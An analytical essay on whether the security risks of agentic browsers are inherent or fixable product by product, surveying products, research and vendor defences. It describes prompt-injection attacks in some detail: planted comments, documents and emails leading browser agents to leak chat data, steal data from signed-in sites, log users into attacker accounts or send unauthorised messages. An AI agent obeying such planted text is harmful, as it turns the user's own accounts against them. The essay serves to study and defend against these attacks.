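# Are the security risks of agentic browsers inherent to the category or fixable product by product?

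## What an agentic browser does and which browser protections it affects

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser with an add-on, whose AI agent can read web pages and, in most products, click, type and navigate for the user. For example, a user can ask for a flight to London in a side panel, and the agent searches, compares flights and fills in the booking form on the airline's site. Perplexity, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered such products in December 2026. The agent often works in accounts where the user is already signed in, so it can read private mail or place an order. An outsider who misdirects the agent gains some of that access. Researchers disagree about whether this danger is inherent to agentic browsers or results from how particular companies have built them.

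### The agent's working loop

A typical agentic browser shows the web page in the main window and a chat panel beside it. The user writes a request in the panel. Software then repeats a short cycle until the task ends or the agent stops to ask the user something.

At the start of each cycle, the browser collects the page's text, its structure (the tree of links, buttons and form fields that the browser builds from the site's code), a screenshot, or some mixture of these, and sends the material to a large language model with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a button, typing into a field or opening another page. Ordinary browser code carries out the action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. In some products, reading the page is also an action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a model that requests a page and receives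 its content as the result.

A running record links each cycle to the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it the interaction history in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. It holds the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses at each step. The agent needs this record to compare prices across sites, but a card number it read on one site may still be in the model's context when it reaches the next.

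The model receives all of this as one stream of input. A conventional program keeps its instructions, the code, apart from the data it processes. A language model gets the user's request and the words of the page side by side, and has to infer which of them to obey. Vendors can label the two and train the model to respect the labels, though that respect is a learned tendency and can fail. In July 2025 Perplexity's browser, Comet, lacked even the labels. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, found that when a user asked for a summary, Comet sent part of the page to the model with nothing to separate it from the user's own words. (Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.)

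Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places text or an image in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment on someone else's post, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. The attack can work even if the user does nothing unusual and never sees the planted material. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites Greshake and colleagues (2023) for the idea. Demonstrations against agentic browsers followed soon after their release.

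### The sandbox and the same-origin policy

People can open web pages written by strangers mostly without harm because an ordinary browser limits what those pages can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner name two main protections. The sandbox keeps web content away from the files and other programs on the user's computer. The same-origin policy isolates websites from one another.

Suppose a user is signed in to their bank in one tab and has a hostile page open in another. At sign-in, the bank's site gave the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests. The bank treats requests carrying that cookie as coming from the user, a state called a logged-in session. The hostile page contains scripts, small programs that run as soon as the page loads, in the same browser that holds the bank's cookie. The sandbox stops those scripts from opening documents on the user's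 disk. The same-origin policy stops them from reading the balance in the other tab, taking the cookie or altering the transfer form. The same-origin policy applies even if the hostile page displays the bank's page in an embedded frame.

The check behind the policy is simple. An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number. When a page loads, the browser labels the page's scripts with the page's origin, and it labels each page's data in the same way. A script that tries to read some data gets it only if the two labels match in all three parts. The rule is strict to the point of pedantry. A site reached over https and the same site reached over plain http count as two origins, and so do the same host name on ports 80 and 8080. Nothing a hostile page contains can talk the browser out of the comparison, because no judgement enters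 into it. (Implementing it everywhere a browser needs it took decades of hardening.)

However, the policy has never restricted the user. A person can copy an account number from the bank's site and paste it into a form on any other site. Wang and colleagues count this as an authorised flow of data between origins, because the person knows about the transfer and performs it. The policy forbids automated flows, which in a traditional browser typically came from scripts.

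### Why the rule does not bind the agent

Most of the security risks of agentic browsers arise because the browser treats the agent roughly as it treats the user, even though the agent is automated, like a script.

In the bank example, the user asks the agent to check a payment, and the agent reads the bank's page. The account details enter the interaction history. Later the agent visits a second site, where planted text misleads the model, and the agent types the details into a form there. The browser allows both steps, since users read their bank pages and fill in forms. No script from one origin requested data belonging to the other, so the browser never compared their labels. The data has still moved from one origin to the other without the user's approval. Wang and colleagues compare the planted text to a "script" for the agent, which seems right, except that the planted text can draw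 on pages a real script could not read.

The agent can also act on the second site, not just carry data to it. In Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration, a Reddit comment misdirected Comet into the user's Perplexity account and mailbox, and the attacker obtained a login code and enough information to take over the account. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the same-origin policy is "effectively useless" in such cases. That is a little too strong as a general description, since the policy still stops hostile scripts, though it does not cover attacks that go through the agent.

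Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that users ask for things that require the agent to see more than one origin at a time, so extending the rule to forbid this would block those requests. A summary of a page may have to include a frame from another site, and a comparison of two shops needs both. Google promotes this as a feature: Gemini in Chrome can draw on up to ten open tabs for one answer, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*. A workable rule therefore has to permit some cross-origin flows and stop others.

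Data can leak between origins with no attacker present. Wang and colleagues call this a passive violation and give the example of a page that embeds a frame from a different site. The user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box on it. The agent includes what it saw in the frame, so the outer site now has the frame's contents.

Some attacks, however, never cross an origin. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent for help replying to email, and a hidden instruction in one message directs it to forward the other messages to the attacker. The planted text, the private mail and the send button can all belong to a single origin, so even a same-origin policy that bound agents perfectly would not stop this attack. Restoring that policy, the protection that agentic browsers most clearly disrupt, would therefore address only part of the danger.

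The sandbox is less affected. An agent that only clicks and types within pages gives hostile code no new way onto the computer, but some products have access beyond the page. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists communication with cooperating programs on the computer among the permissions Chrome may request at installation. Users can also give the agent access to local files so that it can upload them. The safety of these functions depends more on the model and the product's own settings and prompts than on the sandbox.

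### The products and their status in December 2026

Vendors have built agentic browsers in several ways, and product names have changed so quickly that older test results are confusing. A useful distinction between the products is whose logins the agent uses.

Some vendors made a whole browser, such as Perplexity, which still offers Comet under that name. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported a suit over one of its privacy settings on November 30. The complaint describes Comet as Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, plus a set of extensions that install automatically and that Perplexity itself updates, according to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026). No court has tested those allegations. The agent's control of the browser has cost extra since September, when Perplexity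 began requiring "Computer" credits for it, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, also a whole browser, no longer exists. OpenAI launched it in October 2025 and set August 9, 2026 as its last day, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it has gone. This matters for reading the research, a good deal of which used Atlas. The function survives in three places. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser, a cloud browser runs tasks on OpenAI's servers, and an extension works in the user's own Chrome. (OpenAI's pages call it the ChatGPT Chrome extension in one place and the Codex Chrome extension in another.)

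Google and Microsoft added agents to their existing browsers. Google's assistant is Gemini in Chrome, and its auto browse feature acts on pages. Sood (2026) reported in August, in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, that auto browse asks for confirmation before certain sensitive actions. On December 4, Google extended the feature to subscribers on its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

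Earlier tests of Microsoft's Edge covered the Copilot assistant, but a newer product, Copilot Cowork, now does multi-step work on websites. Nopanen (2026) tried it in August and, in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, describes an agent that opens a hidden Edge tab, uses the user's own sign-ins, and is off until an administrator enables it. By November, business customers could start such tasks from Edge's side panel, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner's comparison of seven products in early 2026 also included Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI Mode. Firefox's assistant appeared unable to act on pages, which makes it a borderline case of an agentic browser.

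Anthropic's product is a browser extension called Claude in Chrome, known in earlier tests as Claude for Chrome. It left its pilot phase for all paid plans in August 2026. Its side panel has since become a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. An extension gets its access from permissions the user accepts at installation. OpenAI's extension, for example, may ask to read and change all of the user's data on all websites, but it then applies narrower limits of its own, such as asking before it uses a new site.

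Desktop apps from Anthropic and OpenAI instead give the agent a separate browser. Anthropic promises in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that the agent's browser shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses. According to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI's browser also keeps its own cookies and logins, and OpenAI directs people to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sessions. An agent that starts without the bank's cookie cannot use the user's existing bank session. The separation protects less once the user signs in to the bank inside the agent's browser, and many of the tasks people want done require signing in somewhere.

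### What "inherent" and "fixable" could mean

The risk is that content planted by a third party leads the agent to harm the user. This can happen only if the content deceives the model and the deceived agent is able to do something harmful. The harm may therefore be preventable even if nobody can stop the deception, which is often all people mean when they say prompt injection can't be solved.

"Removed" also needs a sensible standard. Ordinary browsers have security holes too, so the fair test is whether the residual risk, meaning the risk left after every defence, falls to a level people already accept from a browser. The product must also still do its job. An agent that can never touch a logged-in account is much safer, but it loses a large part of what makes an agentic browser worth having.

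With that settled, the dispute comes down to three claims:

1. The risk cannot be removed. Any agent that reads untrusted pages and acts with the user's logins will remain open to harmful deception, whoever builds it.
2. Each vendor can remove the risk alone, through better training, filters, permissions or limits in its own code.
3. The risk can be removed, but only by a rule that all vendors adopt, as they adopted the same-origin policy for scripts.

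Anthropic's conduct fits the view that a vendor can manage the risks alone. The company says its own defences gave it the confidence to make Claude in Chrome generally available, but it also calls prompt injection "a moving target", so it isn't claiming to have eliminated the problem.

The case for a common rule starts with websites, which rely on browsers they don't choose. A bank, for example, relies on every customer's browser to enforce the same-origin policy. If each vendor sets its own boundary for agents, the bank cannot know what a visiting agent may take from its site or bring into it. Chaikin and Sahib hope that browser makers will standardise the boundaries agents rely on, "where appropriate".

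However, Wang and colleagues built a mechanism that tracks where the agent's data came from and asks the user before it crosses origins. They put it into a single open-source browser, BrowserOS, without any other vendor's cooperation, so at least some of the engineering doesn't require an agreement between vendors. A shared rule might still be necessary for another reason, plausibly a commercial one, because a vendor whose agent keeps stopping to ask permission may lose customers to one whose agent does not.

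## The case that the risk comes with the category

The argument against agentic browsers as a category has four premises:

1. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably tell which words to obey.
2. An agentic browser has to read content that strangers wrote.
3. Its agent acts with the user's authority.
4. People find the product useful because it does all of this at once.

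If all four are true, strangers will sometimes control the user's accounts through what they write, and a vendor can prevent that only by removing something that made the product attractive.

The claim about the single stream is true of today's models, but a new kind of model could make it false. Agentic browsers read strangers' content and use the owner's logins because vendors designed them that way, and vendors could change both. The claim about usefulness concerns what people want from a browser. The argument depends on this claim, which has the least evidence of the four.

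### Why the model has no clean fix

Security engineers have dealt with confusion between data and instructions before, and they solved one of the worst cases, SQL injection. It happens when a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types database code into a form can make the database run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program fixes the command's structure first and passes the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

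David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that commands can't be separated from data in a language model as they can in a SQL database. A database engine handles the two differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. On this view, vendors' labels and training only add a distinction to a system that has none of its own. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser separate code from data and has no equivalent in natural language.

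David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix such a program. For language models, David C instead recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code, and possibly not using a model at all where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In the worst case, David C writes, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the system's tools would allow. In an agentic browser, those tools reach the user's signed-in accounts.

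Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Their starting point is the embedding, the step that converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "send" becomes the same numbers whether the user or an attacker wrote it. Now suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

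½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sources' representations differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, the best possible observer still errs 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only when nothing overlaps.

The overlap is certain for single words taken alone, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proving it for the model's later internal states, which also reflect the surrounding text. This gap matters because the surrounding text is what might help a model identify the speaker. Their security property also differs slightly from resistance to injection. It requires that decisions such as authorising a tool depend on what untrusted content means and not on how someone encoded it, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, in any encoding, would pass.

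The theorem supports only the claim that training alone cannot guarantee perfect behaviour from this kind of model. It does not establish how often attacks succeed, and Pant and colleagues expressly exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises the actions.

### How the product's features combine into attacks

The security firm Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and sorted the results by which boundary failed. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's sites.

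Data can cross between these zones in four ways that the firm counts as violations:

- INJECTION: untrusted outside content enters the chat context.
- CTX_IN ("context in"): private data from the user's websites enters the chat context.
- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in"): something in the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in.
- CTX_OUT ("context out"): something in the chat context leaves in a request to the outside.

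Each of these moves is also part of ordinary use. A user may want an agent to read a review, check the calendar, sign in to a shop and open a link, which together involve all four. The harm comes from combining them under an attacker's direction.

| Result | Violations combined | What would break the combination | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | INJECTION | Keeping strangers' content away from the model | Help with the open web |
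| Leaked chat data | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Blocking outgoing requests after the agent reads untrusted content | Links, searches and forms from that point on |
| Theft from another site | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Running the agent without the user's cookies, or blocking outgoing requests | Work in accounts already signed in, or links, searches and forms |
| Login to the attacker's account | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Stopping the agent from changing the user's logins | Signing in through the agent |

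Trail of Bits demonstrated every attack in the table. To produce a false answer, it planted a document that led an agent to tell the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. A false answer does no damage until someone believes it, but it is the hardest result to prevent because the attack needs only the agent's ability to read. The firm suggests showing users the exact text the model will receive, but admits that few people would check a long document and that the display could become "security theater".

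In the chat leak, the agent sent details of the conversation out in a web request. Restricting which sites it could contact did not reliably prevent this, because the testers found indirect routes, including ordinary search queries. The theft from another site also used the victim's logged-in session. The agent opened a private page and sent out a name it found there. In a variant, the agent inferred the user's location from personalised search results.

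One attack could stay within a single site, like Anthropic's email example. When the user asked for a summary, a hostile direct message on Instagram led the agent to leak contact names or pieces of other messages, which it could send out through Instagram's own chat.

These tests support the premises about the product well. They are weaker evidence about the whole category because Trail of Bits does not name the browsers, explaining that the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which designs failed or whether the vendors have since changed them. Some of the findings are plainly maintenance problems, such as browsers running Chromium versions weeks or months behind on security patches. The firm itself blames "inadequate isolation", calls the problems surmountable and wants vendors to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

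### Removing one of three ingredients

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already described a simpler condition for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, however easily the model is fooled. Trail of Bits needed nearly the same combination to steal data from another site. Willison's condition covers only theft, so an agent with no way to send data out could still delete the user's mail.

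Willison distrusts defences that only make deception less likely, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. He gives a filter that catches 95% of attacks "a failing grade". Better models have made this position somewhat harder to defend. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison discusses a test of coding agents, not browsers, that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem for coding agents, but he wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the defence could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

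Outgoing communication is usually the easiest of the three to cut. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing requests. Willison approves of it because the limits appear to be fixed rules that can't be overridden by manipulating a model. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode was "not meant for everyone" and reduced some functionality.

Security restrictions would probably limit a browser more than a chat assistant, because opening a page is itself an outgoing request. Anthropic had restricted the addresses that the page-reading tool in Claude's ordinary chat assistant could open, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already read. The researcher Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. A chat assistant can manage without them,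 but a browser agent that could never follow a link on a page would be much less useful.

### How firmly the critics hold the view

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Brave's researchers Chaikin and Sahib call injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". They had found another weakness in Comet and one in Fellou, a different agentic browser, which sent a page's contents to its model when the user had only asked to visit the page. They conclude that agentic browsing "will be inherently dangerous" until safety improves across the browser landscape, which leaves open the possibility of a fix. Brave was planning its own agentic browsing for more than 100 million users, so it had equally good commercial reasons to criticise rivals and to avoid calling the problem permanent.

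Willison is more pessimistic. Brave had proposed that browsers separate the user's instructions from the page's contents before sending both to the model. In an August 2025 comment on Chaikin and Sahib's earlier findings, Willison replied that the model would still receive a single stream of tokens, and expected the whole concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Four months later, Willison watched an agent "like a hawk" while it found an obscure setting in the configuration of Willison's own website. Willison called this "a very positive experience" but remained deeply sceptical of the category. This is a small piece of evidence from a critic for the premise about usefulness. It also suggests how closely a careful user thinks these agents currently need to be supervised.

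"This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems," Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, said in March when the company announced attacks on Comet and other agentic browsers (Zenity, 2026). In August, CTech quoted him as saying, "This is not a bug we can patch away." Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it stands to gain if browser makers cannot patch the vulnerability themselves.

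Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes complete attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge, with results ranging from stolen mail to control of the victim's computer. These products are built quite differently, so the fact that all five failed suggests a common cause. Some vendors' responses also support this view. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that some vendors issued patches, while others declined and described the behaviour as intended, which would make it part of the product's design rather than a bug.

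But the common cause could be a mistake that the vendors share. In *PleaseFix*, a conference talk abstract, Bargury (2026) complains that vendors rely mainly on safety training and calls the dangerous capabilities "design choices, not vulnerabilities". A vendor can reverse a design choice. Bargury also credits some vendors with hard boundaries, including fixed filters and human review, that made attacks meaningfully more difficult. Zenity says it found ways around such boundaries too. This shows that the ones it encountered were imperfect, but not that no vendor could build a sound one.

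### Whether deception has to lead to harm

Agentic browsers might still be made secure even if their models can always be fooled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as operating systems already treat programs. A phone, for example, limits the damage an untrusted app can do by checking each of its requests against a list of permissions. An agent's browser could likewise check each click or transfer with code that web pages cannot manipulate, so the user's money would be safe even if the model were fooled often.

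The same paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a violation of a conventional security rule in each. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places but mistakenly let one run without it. The attack began by fooling the model and succeeded because of this ordinary gap in the permissions.

Defenders of the category argument can fairly reply that containment removes what users want. Trail of Bits concedes that running the agent without the user's cookies would remove much of the convenience that makes these products attractive. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive of the seven browsers they compared gave their agents only limited information about a page, which makes the agents far less useful. Lee (2026) observes that agentic browsers work across sites by design, whereas traditional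 extensions rarely needed to.

Deciding what the outside code should permit is also difficult. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent gets a new job in every conversation, in ordinary language. "Book me a cheap flight" does not specify which sites may receive a passport number. If a second model works out the permissions, it may also be deceived. If the user sets them, the agent has to keep asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem and does not claim that current products could switch the protection on.

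*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the most precise version of this reply. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. If the agent cannot check, an honest email and a forged one look identical to it, so it must act on both with the same probability, p. The forgery then succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. Any gain in security is therefore an equal loss in usefulness. Moving the decision into outside code doesn't help if that code has only the information the agent has.

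They also tested how persuasive such context can be. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the newest models, to try to make it send a message the user had not authorised. The attacker revised the emails over up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts, and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. It most often forged an earlier message from the user. These results are better evidence that the assistant can be fooled than that the damage can't be contained. The user had asked only for a task such as a summary, and a browser that couldn't send messages during such tasks would have blocked every attack.

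The refund is a harder case because the user does want the agent to act on what a stranger writes. But the proof applies only where the agent cannot check the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a cryptographic signature, a company's records or a question to the user can settle whether the claim is true, and that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which seems plausible.

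This suggests that the premise about usefulness holds for only some tasks. Summarizing a news article requires no logins. Paying a familiar bill requires an account but hardly any text from strangers. Answering a stranger's email requires private data, untrusted content and the power to send, all at once. A browser could give the agent different powers for each task. Wang and colleagues report that their origin checks preserved usefulness in the one browser where they tried them.

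The premises therefore support a narrower claim than that every agentic browser must be dangerous, whoever designs it. When an agent lets text from strangers influence what it does with the user's accounts, and cannot check that text, some risk of harmful deception remains that no vendor can remove without also refusing legitimate requests. The size of that risk depends on how many such tasks people hand over and how often they are willing to let the agent stop and ask.

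## The case that product design decides the risk

People who hold that design decides the risk usually accept that a language model will sometimes obey instructions in text written by a stranger. They reply that secure systems have always contained parts that fail, and that security depends on how much damage each failure can do. In an agentic browser, the vendor largely determines that damage when it chooses which sites the agent can open, whose logins it uses and which actions need the user's approval.

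### Limiting what a mistake can cost

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie to get refunds, and the worker can't be expected to catch all of them, so the company's software caps what any one customer can receive. If the cap is $50, a customer who fools the worker gets no more than $50. Training the worker to recognise lies still saves money, but the cap limits the loss when the training fails.

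Newer attacks make this approach more attractive because they increasingly resemble ordinary persuasion. OpenAI cites an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss such messages because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

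David C of the NCSC relays a rule for setting such limits from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while a model is processing text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the user cannot open the user's files or send mail from the user's account, so an agent reading the stranger's email couldn't either. This would stop a hidden instruction from making the agent forward private mail, but it would also stop the agent from answering the email.

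### Google's design for Chrome

Google described less drastic limits in December 2025, about seven weeks before launching auto browse on January 28, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) concedes that the planner, the Gemini model that reads pages and chooses the next action, is "inherently vulnerable" to injection. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses prompting to make it prefer the user's instructions to the page's. The other parts of the design are for when this fails.

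One of them is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the planner proposes. The critic receives metadata about the action but none of the page's raw content, and it evaluates only whether the action serves the user's request. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

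Planted text can't reach the critic directly, because the critic never receives the page. The text could still influence it indirectly, since it may already have manipulated the planner that proposes the action. Withholding the page also leaves the critic with less information for detecting fraud. If the user has asked the agent to pay an invoice, paying a forged one probably looks much the same in the metadata.

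The other main part, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets, limits where the agent can go. For each task, the full design keeps two lists:

- Read-only origins, whose content the model may receive.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

If an embedded frame's origin is on neither list, Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model, so an advertisement in such a frame on a shopping page cannot mislead the planner. Data the agent has read can go only to the writable origins.

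Suppose the user asks for a T-shirt, and planted text in a customer review misleads the planner into trying to open the user's webmail. The webmail site, unlike the shop, is not on the list, so before Chrome opens it, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. If the critic refuses, as it should, the agent cannot reach the mail even though the user is signed in. Chrome runs the same check when a page itself tries to send the agent to a new origin. An attacker can also hide stolen data in a web address, so ordinary code restricts the addresses the model composes to known, public ones.

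These lists resemble the same-origin policy, except that in Chrome a model helps to write them. Code can then enforce the list exactly. Google keeps web content away from the component that approves origins, which it calls a gating function. The user can add context by sharing a page, but otherwise neither the user nor the website chooses the origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that process would withstand malicious input. The objection seems fair, because the relevance of a webmail site to "sort out my refund" depends on what the user meant, while there is a definite answer to whether two addresses have the same origin.

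The remaining parts detect attacks or bring in the user. A classifier checks every page for injection while the planner works, and it blocks actions based on content it flags as hostile. Chrome prompts the user before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never gets direct access to the password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before a purchase, a payment or a message. Google promises less here than for the banking sites, although these actions can do the most immediate damage.

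| Part of Chrome's design | Code or model | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training and prompting of the planner | Model | How often planted text deceives the agent |
| Injection detector | Model | Actions based on hostile content |
| User Alignment Critic | Model, without raw page content | Actions that do not serve the request |
| Choice of origins | Model, without raw page content | Which sites count as part of the task |
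| Enforcement of the origin lists | Code | What the agent can read and where it can act |
| Check on addresses the model composes | Code | Data leaving inside a web address |
| Confirmation for banking and medical sites | Code, with a fixed list | Visits to the listed sites |
| Confirmation before using a saved password | Code, apparently | Sign-ins the user did not want |
| Pause before purchases and messages | Partly a model, apparently | Consequential actions |

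Google first released a simpler version of this design, which tracked only the read-writable origins, to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. This may be why Chrome's agent could still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it early in 2026.

In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same basic design to business customers, again with the critic, the origin limits and human approval. It says that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant" to the task, but it does not distinguish readable origins from writable ones. The newer features are mostly for employers. A company can apply its data-transfer rules to agents as well as staff, and Chrome's history marks the background pages that an agent opened. An agent also gets no access that the employee lacks, but this does little against injection because the attacker wants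 to misuse access the employee already has.

Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these security boundaries, and the maximum was the same in August as in December. The bounty commits Google to treating some failures as bugs, whereas other vendors told Zenity that similar behaviour was intended.

### Where other vendors set the limits

Mozilla's Firefox had the simplest design in the Washington tests. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page, without any embedded frames, and shows the prompt to the user in the chat. Planted text could still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant send mail or place an order, because the assistant can't act on pages.

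Brave keeps agent browsing in separate storage, so the agent starts without the cookies from the user's ordinary browsing. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of isolation as a short-term measure. When a task needs an account, the user can sign in again inside the agent's storage, which is a nuisance and exposes that account. But signing in to a shop this way exposes only the shop account, whereas an agent with access to all the browser's existing logins may also expose the user's bank and mailbox.

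Anthropic relies more on categories of sites and kinds of action. When it began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still lists sites with adult or pirated content as blocked, but Claude can now open financial sites if the user gives permission.

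Users can also choose how closely to supervise the agent, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it will use, and it must ask before using any others. The plan resembles Chrome's origin lists, except that the user approves it. In the automatic mode, the default in the Cowork side panel, a classifier checks each action and blocks the ones it considers unsafe. A third mode skips all approvals and has no automatic checks on the agent's actions.

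Anthropic's automatic check can view the latest screenshot, which Google withholds from Chrome's critic to protect it. The screenshot may help the check detect a problem that a description of the action would omit, such as an unfamiliar name on a payment form. But the attacker's page can then try to influence the check as well as the agent, and Anthropic accepted some of that risk to keep the added context.

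Anthropic also prohibits some actions in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting messages. The ban on purchases works like the cap on refunds, because it limits the loss even when the user has given the agent access to a financial site. The strength of that limit depends on how Anthropic enforces it. Anthropic also prohibits "completing instructions from emails or web content", but this seems more like a goal than a limit, because the model fails to recognise such instructions when an injection attack succeeds.

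OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's sessions. The browser also had a "Watch mode" that required the user to confirm sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025). Another check, Safe Url, is meant to detect when opening a link would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. When it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

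OpenAI's strictest setting is Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for business and institutional plans in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). When it is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Agent Mode. OpenAI says it disabled some features entirely because it could not give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them.

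Even in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, text planted in a stored page can influence the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI also warns that data might still escape through connected apps or newly discovered techniques.

### OpenAI's case for continuous repair

OpenAI does not think that users need Lockdown Mode's level of protection in most cases. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025), it explains why it lets agents work in live accounts. OpenAI considers prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", unlikely ever to be fully solved, but it expects to keep reducing the danger by finding and fixing weaknesses faster than attackers can use them.

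OpenAI searches for new attacks, partly with an automated attacker it trained for the purpose. When an attack works, the company trains the agent to resist it and uses the record to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It then releases the changes and searches again. Attacks by outsiders can go through the same process. OpenAI believes it can stay ahead because it has full access to its own models, which attackers lack, and a great deal of computing power.

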